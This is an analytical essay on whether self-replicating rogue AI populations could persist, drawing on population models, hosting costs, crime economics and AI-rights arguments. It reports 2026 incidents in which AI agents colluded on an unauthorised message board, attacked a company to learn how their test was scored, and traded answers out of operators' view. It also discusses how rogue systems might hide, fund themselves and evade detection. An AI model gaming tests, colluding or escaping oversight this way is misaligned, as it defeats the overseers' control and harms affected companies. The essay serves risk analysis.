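Copying can also be much faster than detection. Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a 2024 estimate that the median organization takes ten days to detect an intrusion. If a system made one copy a day and its copies did the same, there would be about 1,000 copies after ten days. They would need about as many suitable servers, though, and copying leaves traces, such as large file transfers and unexpected GPU use.

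### Why governments might limit rogue AI but not end it

Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, argued that a capable self-replicating AI would be almost impossible to eradicate because people would keep sharing copies of its weights online. Even if every large cloud company restarted its machines, someone could launch the model again from a home computer. Segerie expected the number of such systems to level off eventually, and compared them to an endemic virus that is hard to eliminate.

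The argument is convincing that the weights would survive, but not that a running population would. If governments shut down every active system and a thousand people still had the weights, the population would be zero until one of those people used them to start a new system.

Others in the debate over Segerie's argument pointed out that large numbers of GPUs are already in private hands around the world, and that many sellers and hosting companies barely check who their customers are. A rogue system could pay people to buy equipment or set up a company to rent it. If it worked as dozens of separate cells, discovering one might not expose the others. On this view, governments could deny rogue systems most of the world's computing power without finding every system, much as police can weaken a secret criminal organization without catching every member.

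Ånestrand's Rogue Replication scenario (2025), a variation on the *AI 2027* forecast, describes what a population of rogue AI systems might look like. The first wave begins in mid-2026, after a developer publishes the weights of a sufficiently capable model. Some people release it carelessly, and others release it with money and a goal. By November 2026 there are about 100,000 rogue systems. About 70 percent of them work to earn money, 20 percent carry out cyberwarfare, 7 percent have various other goals and 3 percent try to cause destruction.

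Governments in the scenario can't remove all the rogue systems without shutting down most data centers, which would cost too much. So they go after the most harmful systems first and start monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power. They keep the destructive group small, but other systems keep joining it, so it never disappears. The total number of rogue systems reaches about a million by early 2027, after a more powerful model leaks.

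This is a scenario, not evidence that any of it will happen. None of the 2026 incidents described below involved close to 100,000 independent systems. The total also includes agents that states deployed for cyberwarfare, which would not be rogue if the states could still control them.

The cost of running so many systems is another reason for doubt. Air and colleagues estimate that renting a processor that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour. If each of the 100,000 systems needed its own processor, rent would total $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion a year. Several systems can share a processor, so the cost could be much lower, but they would still need a large income or a lot of stolen computing power.

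### Whether rogue systems could pay for hosting

Skeptics think the cost of hosting would keep rogue AI rare. The best open-weight models need expensive equipment and considerable skill to run, and a rogue system has to compete for that equipment with legitimate businesses. Suppose a processor rents for $1.50 an hour. A rogue system that earns $1.20 an hour by running a small model on it loses 30 cents an hour, while a company with a better model might earn $4. If demand pushed the rent up to $3, the company would still make a profit, but the rogue system would lose even more and have to give up the processor.

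The rogue system's position would also tend to get worse. As better models became available, customers would pay less for the work of an old one. To keep up, the rogue system would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies' models, with far less computing power and while hiding from the authorities. Growth would make hiding harder, since a group of systems that spends millions of dollars attracts more attention from banks, tax officials and police than one that spends a few thousand.

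Rogue systems would have some advantages over legitimate companies. They wouldn't need to recover the cost of training the model, and they could do illegal work that legitimate companies refuse, such as fraud. They might also steal computing power instead of paying for it. Crawley and Tanaka cite cryptojacking, in which hackers secretly use other people's computers to produce cryptocurrency, as a precedent. But theft is risky because an owner who notices the missing capacity has a good reason to look for the cause.

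The skeptics' case is strong against a huge, self-funding population but much weaker against a small one. At $1 to $2 an hour each, 20 systems would cost about $15,000 to $29,000 a month, which a successful fraud gang or one rich enthusiast could afford. Even if the systems always lost money, a population could last permanently if people kept releasing new ones with enough money to run for a few weeks.

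### How new releases could sustain a population

The fixed-inflow model of a criminal population, in which recruits arrive from outside at a steady rate, applies directly to releases and escapes. If 10 new rogue systems appear each month and the authorities remove 50 percent of the total each month, the population settles at

10 / 0.5 = 20

systems. Each month 10 disappear and 10 arrive. No system has to copy itself, and every one of them eventually shuts down.

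If the systems do copy themselves, the second model, in which members recruit members, comes in as well. The two can operate together. With 50 percent removed each month, the outcome depends on how many copies each system makes:

| Copies per system each month | No new releases or escapes | 10 new systems a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | dies out, halving every month | settles at 20 |
| 0.3 | dies out, shrinking 20% a month | settles at 50 |
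| 0.4 | dies out, shrinking 10% a month | settles at 100 |
| 0.6 | grows 10% a month | grows faster |

In the middle rows, each lineage (a system and all its descendants) dies out because its members make too few copies to replace themselves, but the population as a whole lasts. Investigators who watched a few lineages die out might conclude that the threat was passing, even though the total population hadn't changed.

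Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, proves this result in a more general form and shows that a growing source can be worse than a steady one. Suppose companies run *H* authorized agents and a share *c* of them escapes each month. Let *a* be the factor by which the number of authorized agents grows each month, and let *b* be the number of rogue systems, counting both survivors and new copies, that each existing rogue system leaves a month later. If *b* is less than one, every rogue lineage dies out. But if *a* is greater than one, the rogue population approaches

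*cH* / (*a* − *b*)

and grows as fast as the authorized one. For example, take 100,000 authorized agents, growth of 10 percent a month, one escape per 10,000 agents each month and a *b* of 0.5. The formula gives about 17 rogue systems at the start and about 164 two years later. The authorities would have to cut the escape rate by about nine-tenths over those two years just to prevent an increase.

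Shutdowns also change which systems remain. Cadotte compares this to antibiotics, which kill the vulnerable bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Suppose half of 100 rogue systems are careless, with an 80 percent chance of removal each month, and half are careful, with a 20 percent chance. The authorities remove 50 in the first month. Of the 50 that remain, 40 are careful, so the same effort removes only 16, or 32 percent, in the second month. If copies inherit their parents' instructions and habits, the removal rate could keep falling even though the authorities work just as hard.

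A small population sustained by new releases therefore seems quite possible with current technology. It would need only people willing to release systems and authorities who take some time to find them. To last without those people, a population would have to make copies faster than they are removed, and the papers raise the possibility that whether it can do so could depend on its size.

### When a larger population replicates more easily

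In ecology, a strong Allee effect occurs when animals do better in groups, so that a small population shrinks but a larger one grows. Crawley and Tanaka apply the idea to AI agents that cooperate on hacking. If the agents work separately, doubling their number doubles both the agents gained and the agents lost, so size doesn't affect whether the population grows. If they divide up the search for a way into a computer network and share what they find, each attempt to break in becomes more likely to succeed as the population grows.

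In their model, a group of *N* agents succeeds with probability

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(*N* / *N*₀)^−*β*

where *p*₀ is the success rate of a group of size *N*₀ and *β* measures how much the agents gain by cooperating. A success adds new agents in proportion to the size of the group. In one example, 16 agents succeed 10 percent of the time, but the population needs a success rate of 20 percent to make up for its losses. The benefit of cooperation is small, since each doubling of the group reduces the chance of failure by only about 2.4 percent of its previous value. Even so, the group reaches the required rate at about 463 agents. A company that tested 16 agents would see a population that could only shrink, but 500 of the same agents could keep growing.

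Crawley and Tanaka stress that they have not shown that current agents are near such a threshold. Their model favors growth because it assumes that targets never run out and that each agent's risk of removal stays the same as the population grows. A larger population would probably be easier to detect, and the extra removals could create a ceiling like the one that limits criminal groups. The relevant tests are also small. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a famous mathematics problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16. Crawley and Tanaka recommend testing larger groups in closed environments before anyone deploys groups of that size.

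Different kinds of rogue system could also help each other reach the numbers they need to survive. In one of Cadotte's examples, each of two lineages shrinks by a quarter per generation on its own. One might be good at stealing passwords and the other at finding computing power, so each makes more copies when the other is common. If both start with 100 members, their total grows to about 12,800 in 15 generations, whereas either lineage alone would fall to about one. If both start with fewer than 50, both die out. Haiti's rival gangs similarly became much harder to control after they joined forces.

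Such a threshold would help defenders as long as the population stayed below it, because the population would then shrink without anyone having to find the last copy. Steady releases of new agents could remove that advantage. We can add them to Crawley and Tanaka's example by supposing that half of the agents disappear each month and that a successful attack adds 2.5 new agents for each existing one. With 10 releases a month, the population settles at about 77, almost four times as many as if the agents never replicated. With 13 a month, it keeps growing and eventually passes the threshold of 463. In this example, preventing three of the 13 monthly releases would keep the population small and stable.

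### The agent incidents of 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had no permission to use. About 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI did not realize until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

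The incident shows that agents can cooperate in large numbers without permission and that their operator can take a week to notice. But the agents were running on OpenAI's systems, so they did not have to find hosting or earn money. The group grew by drawing in agents that OpenAI had already started, so its growth is no evidence that it could have replaced lost members outside those systems. OpenAI could stop the agents by ending the test and shutting down their processes.

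In September, Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how volunteers then searched other websites for the agents' odd names and repeated phrases. They found likely activity on at least 14 websites, including one for a high school chemistry class. Most of these finds were only a few posts, and much of the activity is unconfirmed. OpenAI acknowledged only the activity on the German wiki.

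The messages show that agents were communicating where their operators might not look, but not where the agents were running or who was paying for the computers. An agent in a company's data center can post on a public wiki as easily as one that has escaped. Volunteers have not traced most of the newer sites to any company.

A rogue group could also form without leaving a company's computers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) judged it plausible that agents in use at leading AI companies had both the means and a reason to set up a small group of this kind that would run without people's knowledge.

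To show that a self-sustaining population exists, investigators would need to find agents that kept running after their original operator had shut down its own systems. They could use server logs and payment records to establish who controlled the computers and whether the agents paid for them or stole access. They would then have to follow the population for several months and record where each new system came from. If most new systems were copies made by existing members, and the total held steady while the authorities removed some members, the population would be sustaining itself. If the total fell whenever people stopped releasing new systems, the authorities could end the population by preventing releases.

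## Whether rogue AI systems would hold back as criminals do

Haiti's gangs would lose income if the country collapsed completely, which gives them a reason to hold back. If a population of rogue AI systems lasted, the harm it did would depend partly on whether its members also had something to lose.

### Olson's stationary bandit

Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s, taxed his subjects heavily but also used his army against bandits, and most people in his territory apparently preferred him to them. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, by the economist Mancur Olson (1993), explains this preference by comparing two kinds of bandit. A roving bandit takes what he can and leaves, so he loses nothing if his victims stop producing. A stationary bandit takes a share of output every year and has reason to protect his subjects, because his income falls when they produce less. Olson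 compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

How far this restrains him depends on the size of his share. He gains from a destructive act if

*g* > *sD*

where *g* is what he takes, *D* is the output he destroys and *s* is his share of output. A group that takes 5 percent bears only $5 of each $100 it destroys, so it would do $100 of damage to steal anything worth more than $5. A ruler who takes a third would need to steal more than $33. The same applies to protection, since the 5 percent group would spend $1 on preventing damage only if that saved at least $20. In Medellín, the quarter of businesses that pay the local gang give up roughly 3 percent of their profits, so the gangs' stake in local business is probably smaller still.

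Even a group that takes a small share of an economy's output would lose all its income if the economy collapsed. It therefore has a strong reason to avoid certain collapse, though a much weaker reason to avoid a small risk of it. Suppose an economy's future output is worth $20 billion and a gang's 5 percent share is worth $1 billion. A deal with a 1 percent chance of destroying the economy would cost the gang $10 million on average and everyone else $190 million. If the deal pays the gang $20 million, a gang that cares only about its average income will accept it.

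A bandit also has to expect to stay in order to have a reason to hold back. Suppose a truck is worth $50,000 and its owner pays a gang $3,000 a year. A gang that expects to control the road for 20 years will collect $60,000 and should leave the truck alone, but one that expects to last five years would collect only $15,000 and should steal it. Olson made this point about dictators who expect a short reign. The kingpin strategy may therefore have another drawback, since a boss who expects police to capture him next year has little reason to protect future income.

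Competition also weakens a gang's stake in holding back. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) attributes a bandit's restraint to his monopoly over crime in his territory. If three gangs charge equal tolls on one road, a gang that drives away some of the trucks bears only a third of the lost toll income.

The theory also assumes the bandit wants income. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that rulers such as Stalin and Mao did not behave like profit-maximizers. Olson himself thought autocrats did most of their damage by pursuing military power, prestige and territory.

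### Personal reasons to hold back

Criminals would have reasons to avoid a catastrophe even if they took no share of output. It would endanger their children along with everyone else's. Pablo Escobar was attached enough to his son to phone him from hiding, and he died after police traced the calls. Bosses also own houses and legal businesses that the state can seize, and Cosa Nostra's move into legal business has given its members more to lose. Each criminal can also go to prison or die, whatever happens to the group.

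These ties usually matter more to an individual than the group's share of the economy does. But they protect people he knows and places he uses, so they give him little reason to spare strangers in another country.

### The Gulf Cartel's apology

In March 2023, gunmen in Matamoros, Mexico, fired on and kidnapped four Americans who had crossed from Texas so that one of them could have cosmetic surgery. Two of the Americans died in the attack, and a stray bullet apparently killed a Mexican woman nearby. Within a week, a faction of the Gulf Cartel left five bound men for the authorities with a letter of apology. Pena, Stevenson and Pollard (2023), in *The Mexican cartel that apparently kidnapped and killed Americans says it self-policed*, report that the faction blamed the men's lack of discipline and claimed that the cartel's rules protected the innocent.

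The security analyst David Saucedo explained the surrender more practically, saying the killings had brought in the National Guard and army special forces, which made it very difficult to sell drugs locally or move them across the border. The surrender is therefore consistent with the group wanting the soldiers to leave, and it is better evidence that the group feared the state than that it cared about Matamoros.

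The punishment may not have been real. Saucedo warned that a leader could have approved the attack and then offered up "sacrificial lambs." The Express Tribune reported that a source close to the investigation also doubted that the five were responsible. In 2008, traffickers in Michoacán threw grenades into a crowd and killed eight people. A cartel then kidnapped three men, beat them until they confessed and blamed a rival group, and handed them over.

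Cartels can also provoke the state into acting against their rivals. In 2021 gunmen drove into Reynosa, near Matamoros, and killed 14 bystanders, apparently to draw a police crackdown on the rival group that controlled the city. The attackers had no reason to hold back if the police would go after their enemies instead of them.

### The Sinaloa faction's fentanyl ban

In April 2023 US prosecutors unsealed charges against more than 20 members and associates of the Sinaloa Cartel, including three of El Chapo's sons. In October, banners signed by their faction, Los Chapitos, announced a ban on making, selling or moving fentanyl in Sinaloa. KRGV's *Banners purportedly from Mexico's Sinaloa cartel say gang has sworn off sales* (2023) notes that experts quickly doubted the claim, because fentanyl was one of the cartel's biggest sources of income.

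The faction had also falsely denied ever dealing in fentanyl. Joaquín Guzmán López, one of the brothers, later admitted in his plea agreement that he had coordinated shipments of it, according to the IRS's *Joaquin Guzman Lopez—Son of “El Chapo” and a head of Sinaloa*.

But the ban seems to have been real. InSight Crime's *How Fentanyl Producers in Mexico Are Adapting to a Challenging Market* describes an order from the faction to stop all production in the state. Mexico News Daily's *Cartels scale up anti-fentanyl campaign* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the faction enforced the order with violence to reduce American pressure, and that other drugs would probably replace the income. Some producers moved north to Baja California and Sonora, according to Latin Times.

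It is harder to tell whether less fentanyl reached the United States. Border seizures fell from 1,445 kilograms in April 2023 to 598 in October, according to Mexico News Daily's *Has the notorious Sinaloa Cartel reduced the amount of fentanyl it is*. But seizures depend on enforcement as well as supply, and other groups also sold the drug. American overdose deaths have dropped sharply since mid-2023, but Bloomberg Law's *US Overdose Deaths Drop as Fentanyl Supply Weakens, Study Finds* (2026) describes research that links the drop to a supply shock, probably caused by tighter Chinese controls on the chemicals used to make fentanyl. The University of Virginia's *Cartel Decapitation Disrupts Fentanyl Supply Chains* instead credits enforcement against the Sinaloa Cartel.

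Even if the ban was sincere, it is poor evidence that traffickers protect the society they sell to. The US government says the faction had sold fentanyl for eight years and killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. It imposed the ban after the indictments. At the time, a pill cost as little as 35 cents in one Arizona border city and the market may have been oversupplied, so the ban may not have cost the faction much.

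### Organized crime and nuclear smuggling

If organized crime groups avoid trades that could ruin everyone, they should stay away from nuclear material. Kershner (2014) argues in *Trafficking Nuclear and Radiological Materials* that large groups mostly do. He found only five cases implicating transnational groups or organized crime in reports covering 2002 to 2011. In his view, a group that helped terrorists get such material would risk being treated as a terrorist organization and attacked by governments' militaries, which would endanger the income from its other crimes.

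Zaitseva (2007), in *Organized Crime, Terrorism and Nuclear Trafficking*, found more involvement, connecting organized crime to 40 of 426 thefts, seizures and other deliberate incidents from 2001 to 2005. Her definition of organized crime includes even three people running a continuing illegal business, which could explain much of the difference between the two counts. Only two of the 40 cases involved highly enriched uranium, the kind a bomb needs.

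Some criminals have been willing to handle radioactive material. In 1998, police in Rome seized a uranium fuel bar from members of an Italian mafia clan. The bar had been stolen from a reactor in Kinshasa. In 2002, Kazakh agents caught two smugglers with a large stock of heroin and 1.5 kilograms of uranium oxide. The material seized in either case could not have made a bomb, but the people involved evidently didn't consider the trade off-limits.

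The small number of cases may also reflect a shortage of customers. Zaitseva could not identify an end user in any of the 40 cases, and sellers often passed material from one group to the next, hoping to find a buyer. Skilled smugglers may also be harder to catch. Zaitseva and Hand studied 700 incidents from 1991 to 2002 and include organized crime groups among the middlemen. Kershner criticizes the two researchers for inferring a hidden market without direct proof. Lawlor believes organized crime has begun to provide the contacts and transport that amateur thieves around the Black Sea lacked.

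So the record is consistent with restraint but doesn't establish it. Undercover police could collect better evidence by recording how many trafficking groups turn down an offer to buy or move uranium, because a refusal would show that a group held back when it had a customer.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, tried to cause deaths on a scale that organized crime groups avoid. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the world was about to end in a great war and that killing people could save their souls. Aum recruited chemists and other scientists. In 1993 it tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo, but the strain it used was harmless. In June 1994 its members released sarin, a nerve gas, in Matsumoto and killed eight people. On 20 March 1995 they released it on five Tokyo subway trains, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

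Aum had many of the ties that are supposed to restrain criminals. It had thousands of members in Japan, many with families outside the movement, and it owned land and profitable businesses, including computer shops. Japan could also execute Aum's leaders, and in 2018 it hanged Asahara and 12 others. None of this stopped the attacks, because Asahara expected the world to end soon and so had little reason to protect his future income.

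Yet even Aum, whose aims made mass killing acceptable, cared about its own survival. It seems to have timed the subway attack to disrupt a police raid, and it made the sarin in a hurry, which reduced the number of deaths.

### What rogue AI systems would have to lose

Rogue AI systems would depend on people more completely than a cartel does, at least for now. People run the power stations, repair the data centers and make the chips. If a tenth of the rogue systems' processors failed each year and nobody made new ones, about a third would be left after ten years. Without electricity, the systems would stop much sooner. A system with the goal of running for decades would therefore have a strong reason not to destroy the economy.

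Rogue AI systems would have less reason to leave people alone as machines took over human work. Suppose a group of these systems expects future computing power worth $100 billion to it, and could gain another $30 billion by taking the land, energy and equipment that people use. If 90 percent of its computing power depends on human work, destroying human society would cost it $90 billion, so it should leave people alone. If automation reduced that dependence to 20 percent, the attack would cost only $20 billion, and the group would come out $10 billion ahead.

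This dependence would also give a rogue AI reason to protect people only insofar as they contribute to the production it needs, much as a rancher looks after his cattle because he plans to sell them. It could try to bribe or threaten engineers it needed at a chip factory, but it would have no similar reason to care about someone who grows food on the other side of the world.

Dependence would not prevent smaller harms either. A population of 20 systems that lived on fraud would take a tiny share of world output, so it would bear only a tiny share of any damage it did. By Olson's reasoning, it would behave more like a roving bandit than a stationary one, and the ease of moving to another server would strengthen that tendency.

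The threat of punishment may also deter AI systems less than it deters criminals. Suppose 100 copies of a system pursue the same goal and will lose five copies if they commit a crime. If they care only about the goal, they lose 5 percent of their capacity and may replace it within days. A gang of 100 men might also replace five members quickly, but each man has personal reasons to avoid being one of the five. Prison might mean little to a system that didn't care about the passage of time. If the authorities switched it off for 20 years, it would notice no delay when it restarted.

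Copies of a rogue AI have some reason to be cautious, because if all 100 behave alike, investigators who catch one may learn how to find the rest. A reckless copy would therefore endanger the others, which might stop it or hand it over, much as the Gulf Cartel handed over five men. But the group would lose little by giving up a copy if it could make another the same day.

An AI system has no children or family home, and nobody knows whether advanced systems would value the survival of a particular copy. An AI system's restraint would therefore depend more on its goal than a criminal's does. A system that pursues money for its own sake resembles a cartel, because it needs banks, customers and a currency that people accept. Finishing a calculation requires processors but creates no lasting need for people, and if a system with that goal can finish in a week, the state of the economy next year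 is irrelevant to its goal.

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to have had a short-term aim, since they were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored. They took no income from Hugging Face and had little to lose if the company failed. The attack was far from a catastrophe, but it fits Olson's point that an attacker with no lasting share in a victim's success has little reason to spare that victim.

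### Giving AI systems a legal stake

If AI systems lack a reason to protect human society, people could try to give them one. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make this case in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They start from AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. People want to switch off or retrain such systems, and the systems want to prevent that. Each side may gain by attacking first, as in this example with invented payoffs, where people's payoff comes first:

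| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People leave AI alone | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| People attack | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1 instead of the 2 it would get if neither attacked. A promise to treat AI well would not change this, because people would still gain by breaking it.

Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue over broken ones. Humans and AI systems could then trade with each other, and either side would lose that trade by attacking. If trade raises the value of peace from 2 to 4 for each side, and a surprise attack is still worth 3, neither side has a reason to attack a peaceful partner. The deals can start small, so neither has to trust the other with much at first. Property would also give courts something to take from a system that caused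 harm.

Trade could continue even if AI became better than people at every job. Suppose an AI system can do $1,000 worth of research or $100 worth of bookkeeping in an hour. If a person will do the same bookkeeping for $50, the system gains by paying the person and spending the hour on research.

The economist Robin Hanson made a related argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compared living among much more capable robots to retiring in a foreign country. Retirees there have few useful skills to offer, so they mainly need the residents to obey the law and respect their property. If robots use the same law to protect their property from each other, breaking it to rob people would endanger their own wealth. For example, if people own 1 percent of everything and the robots take it and divide it equally, each robot becomes about 1 percent richer. If the theft raises a robot's chance of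 being the next victim by more than about 1 percentage point, the robot can expect to lose more than it gained.

These are the strongest arguments for giving AI systems a legal stake. They don't depend on AI having the right values, and the stake could last after people stop being useful to AI systems, because the law would also protect those systems from each other.

However, the history of North America gives a good reason to doubt Hanson's version. Settlers there kept fairly secure property rights among themselves while they took land from Native Americans. The distinction between the two groups was clear and nobody expected it to change, so the theft did not make the settlers' own farms much less safe. The distinction between people and AI systems would be at least as clear.

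Trade may not protect people forever either. A system that can hire a person for $50 could instead take the land and energy that person uses. If those would earn the system $80 and nothing stops it, robbery pays better than trade. Even while trade is worth more than an attack, each side in the table should still strike first if it expects the other to. Rights help only if both sides believe they will last, and a future legislature could repeal them.

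Copying would also make it awkward to give AI systems legal rights. A system could sign a contract and pass the money to another copy, leaving itself with nothing for a court to take. Regulators would need a way to register systems and make related copies responsible for each other's debts.

Rights for authorized AI systems might make escape less attractive. But a rogue system already operates outside the law, and these rights give it no stake in obeying the law unless it can come forward and claim them. Some former yakuza have few alternatives to fraud, which suggests why offering rogue systems a legal way back could matter.

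But an amnesty might also encourage escapes. In the fixed-inflow model, with 10 new rogue systems a month and a monthly removal rate of 50 percent, the population settles at 20. If surrenders under an amnesty raised the removal rate to 80 percent, but escapes doubled to 20 a month, the population would settle at 20 / 0.8, or 25. Offering rights before a system escapes therefore looks safer than rewarding it afterward.

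### How to tell interest from weakness

A rogue system that does no serious harm may simply be unable to do any. It may also fear a shutdown, or it may need the people it could hurt. Researchers could separate these explanations by putting AI agents in a closed, simulated economy and changing one condition at a time:

| Change in the simulation | If weakness held the agents back | If fear of shutdown did | If a stake in the economy did |
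|---|---|---|---|
| Agents gain the ability to cause serious harm | more harm | no change | no change |
| Nobody can detect or punish them | no change | more harm | no change |
| They no longer need people's work or trade | no change | no change | more harm |

Agents that held back in every row might have good values, or they might have recognized the test. Researchers would need to hide the test's purpose and check that the agents could do the harmful task when told to. They should also vary how long the agents expect to keep running, because Olson's theory predicts more damage from agents that expect to stop soon.

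Outside the laboratory, the most convincing evidence would be a rogue system giving up money to avoid or prevent damage. If investigators found that a rogue system had gained control of a power company's computers and left the controls alone, though it could have collected a ransom without much risk, weakness and fear would be poor explanations. The evidence would be stronger if a system spent its own money to stop another rogue system from damaging the grid, as Feng used his army against bandits. Investigators would still have to ask whether it was protecting its electricity supply or removing a competitor.

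## Whether a contained population of rogue AI could be tolerated

Societies can live with organized crime because its harm, though terrible, is limited. UNODC's *Global Study on Homicide* (2023) links organized crime to 22 percent of the world's intentional homicides between 2015 and 2021, or about 700,000 deaths, a toll comparable to that of armed conflict. This is around 100,000 deaths a year, or roughly one person in 80,000. UN News (2026) reports that organized crime is behind about half of all homicides in parts of the Western Hemisphere, and that drug trafficking also drives hundreds of thousands of overdose deaths.

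Organized crime causes deaths that can't be undone, but societies usually recover from it. Ecuador's homicides rose by 407 percent between 2016 and 2022 as drug gangs fought each other, while El Salvador's have fallen sharply since 2015. Most of the population and economy survived in both countries, so a government whose policy failed could try another.

States might not get a second chance with a rogue AI. A population of rogue AIs that did little harm for decades might still be intolerable if one system could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. This is a tail risk, a small probability of a very large loss.

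### How a small yearly risk adds up

If the risk of catastrophe is *h*₁ in the first year, *h*₂ in the second and so on, the chance of escaping one for *T* years is

(1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₜ)

where *h*ₜ is the risk in the last year. Small differences in the yearly risk, or in its trend, make a large difference over a century:

| Yearly risk of catastrophe | Chance of escaping one for 100 years |
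|---|---|
| 0.1%, constant | 90% |
| 1%, constant | 37% |
| 1% at first, falling by a tenth each year | 90% |
| 0.1% at first, rising by 5% each year | 7% |

In the third row, the yearly risks add up to about 10 percent (0.01 / 0.1), however long the population lasts. A constant yearly risk of 0.1 percent also adds up to about 10 percent over a century, but over 1,000 years it would leave only a 37 percent chance of avoiding disaster. So whether the risk falls over time can matter more than its present size.

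The yearly risk of catastrophe is roughly the number of rogue systems times the chance that any one of them causes a catastrophe that year. With 1,000 systems and a chance of one in a million each, the risk is 0.1 percent. If better models raised each system's chance by 50 percent a year, the authorities would have to cut the population by 40 percent a year to reduce the total risk by a tenth. If they cut it by only 20 percent, the total risk would rise by 20 percent a year. Stronger defenses could also lower each system's chance of causing a catastrophe. Toleration is therefore reasonable only if defenses improve faster than rogue systems become more capable.

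### What the enforcement-cost formula implies

Under the earlier formula for the cheapest level of enforcement, √(*cI* / *h*), the state tolerated 5,000 members when each did $1 million of harm a year (*h*). If each member also has a one-in-ten-million chance each year of causing a catastrophe that we value at $1,000 trillion, the expected annual harm per member rises by $100 million. This is about a hundredfold increase, but the tolerated number falls only tenfold, to about 500.

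Even this policy would require the authorities to find the average member within six months instead of five years, and the combined cost of harm and enforcement would rise from $10 billion to about $100 billion a year.

If each member's chance of causing a catastrophe then rose another hundredfold, to one in 100,000, the formula would give a tolerable population of about 50 members. The total yearly risk would rise from 0.005 percent to 0.05 percent, because the danger per member would grow faster than the population shrank. Under the cheapest policy, the total risk of catastrophe therefore rises as each rogue system becomes more dangerous.

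That result is a good reason not to rely on the formula alone. The formula treats extinction as a very large financial loss, and the $1,000 trillion figure is invented. Someone who thinks no sum could compensate for extinction would want far fewer rogue systems than the formula allows. The formula also leaves out the option of paying once to eliminate the rogue population permanently.

### Why people might keep the upper hand

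The best argument for toleration is that rogue systems would be a small minority facing people who also have advanced AI. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano considers a world where unaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with people's, control 1 percent of resources and people control the rest. The people could be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned systems. If each group can gain influence as effectively as those systems can, each should end up with about the same share as they do, and people would keep about 99 percent.

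The argument depends on strategy as well as size. Christiano assumes that if a rogue system invented a better way to make money or break into computers, people could use an equally good strategy with the help of their own AI systems. Rogue systems would also have to spend effort on hiding, which authorized systems would not.

The argument depends on people having AI systems that are capable and trustworthy. It also weakens if people spend their resources on things other than gaining long-term influence. If the unaligned systems held 1 percent of resources and spent all of it on gaining influence, while people spent only a tenth of theirs, the systems' share of influence would be 1 / (1 + 9.9), or about 9 percent instead of 1 percent.

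A more serious problem is that both sides can lose. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the assumption, gives an example in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*. Two players, A and B, take turns deciding whether to press a button that gives the presser a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of destroying both players. If both pass, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and mutual destruction at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0.

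Player B will press its button if it gets the chance, because 60 percent is better than 50. Player A moves first and can expect 1.8 from pressing, 1.2 from passing and 2 from surrendering, so it surrenders. B wins everything, even though their buttons are equally good, because A has more to lose from mutual destruction. A rogue system that didn't care whether people survived could have the same advantage over them. Strategy-stealing works when the players are dividing something of fixed value, but a catastrophe would destroy much of what they were competing for.

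### Why a few systems might be enough

In a Washington scenario exercise based on the *AI 2027* forecast, players faced a rogue superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. They unplugged the servers internationally but took several months to secure everything, and by then the AI was hiding on a few computers. Most players concluded that it would probably outmaneuver everyone else. The players had also switched off the AI systems that might have competed with it.

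This exercise shows what its players expected, so it is weak evidence about what would happen. But it also shows a problem with relying on friendly AI for defense. If people can keep up with a rogue superintelligence only by letting their own systems act faster than anyone can check, they have to give more power to systems that might also go rogue. They might have to keep building stronger systems for as long as a rogue one could be hiding.

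Christiano also described how apparent control could fail suddenly. In another 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*, he warned that influence-seeking AI systems might behave well as long as that served their purposes. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack could then start a chain of failures from which people could not recover. He was mainly concerned with systems that people had deployed, but escaped systems could exploit the same kind of crisis.

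For example, if a major shock has a 5 percent chance of happening in any year and rogue systems have a 10 percent chance of breaking out during one, the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.5 percent. Over a century, the risk is 39 percent. There is a 36 percent chance that the first 20 years pass without a shock, so two quiet decades would be little evidence of whether containment could survive one.

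In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Severe punishment would deter most people, but he expects some would destroy a city out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, or as part of an extortion plot. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly for it. Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million could plausibly be beyond deterrence, which would mean more than 8,000 people worldwide.

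Reducing that group might help surprisingly little. Suppose a new weapon lets one person kill anywhere from a million people to nearly everyone, a range of about four powers of ten, with each power of ten equally likely. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if the full number would have been enough to cause it and half would not. Halving is a drop of about 0.3 powers of ten, so the chance that it prevents devastation is about 0.3 / 4, or 7.5 percent. Bostrom gives 5 to 10 percent.

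Some rogue AIs could add to this danger by pursuing destructive goals of their own, and others by selling their skills to people who have such goals. A group like Aum Shinrikyo could buy scientific help from a system whose only goal was to pay for its servers.

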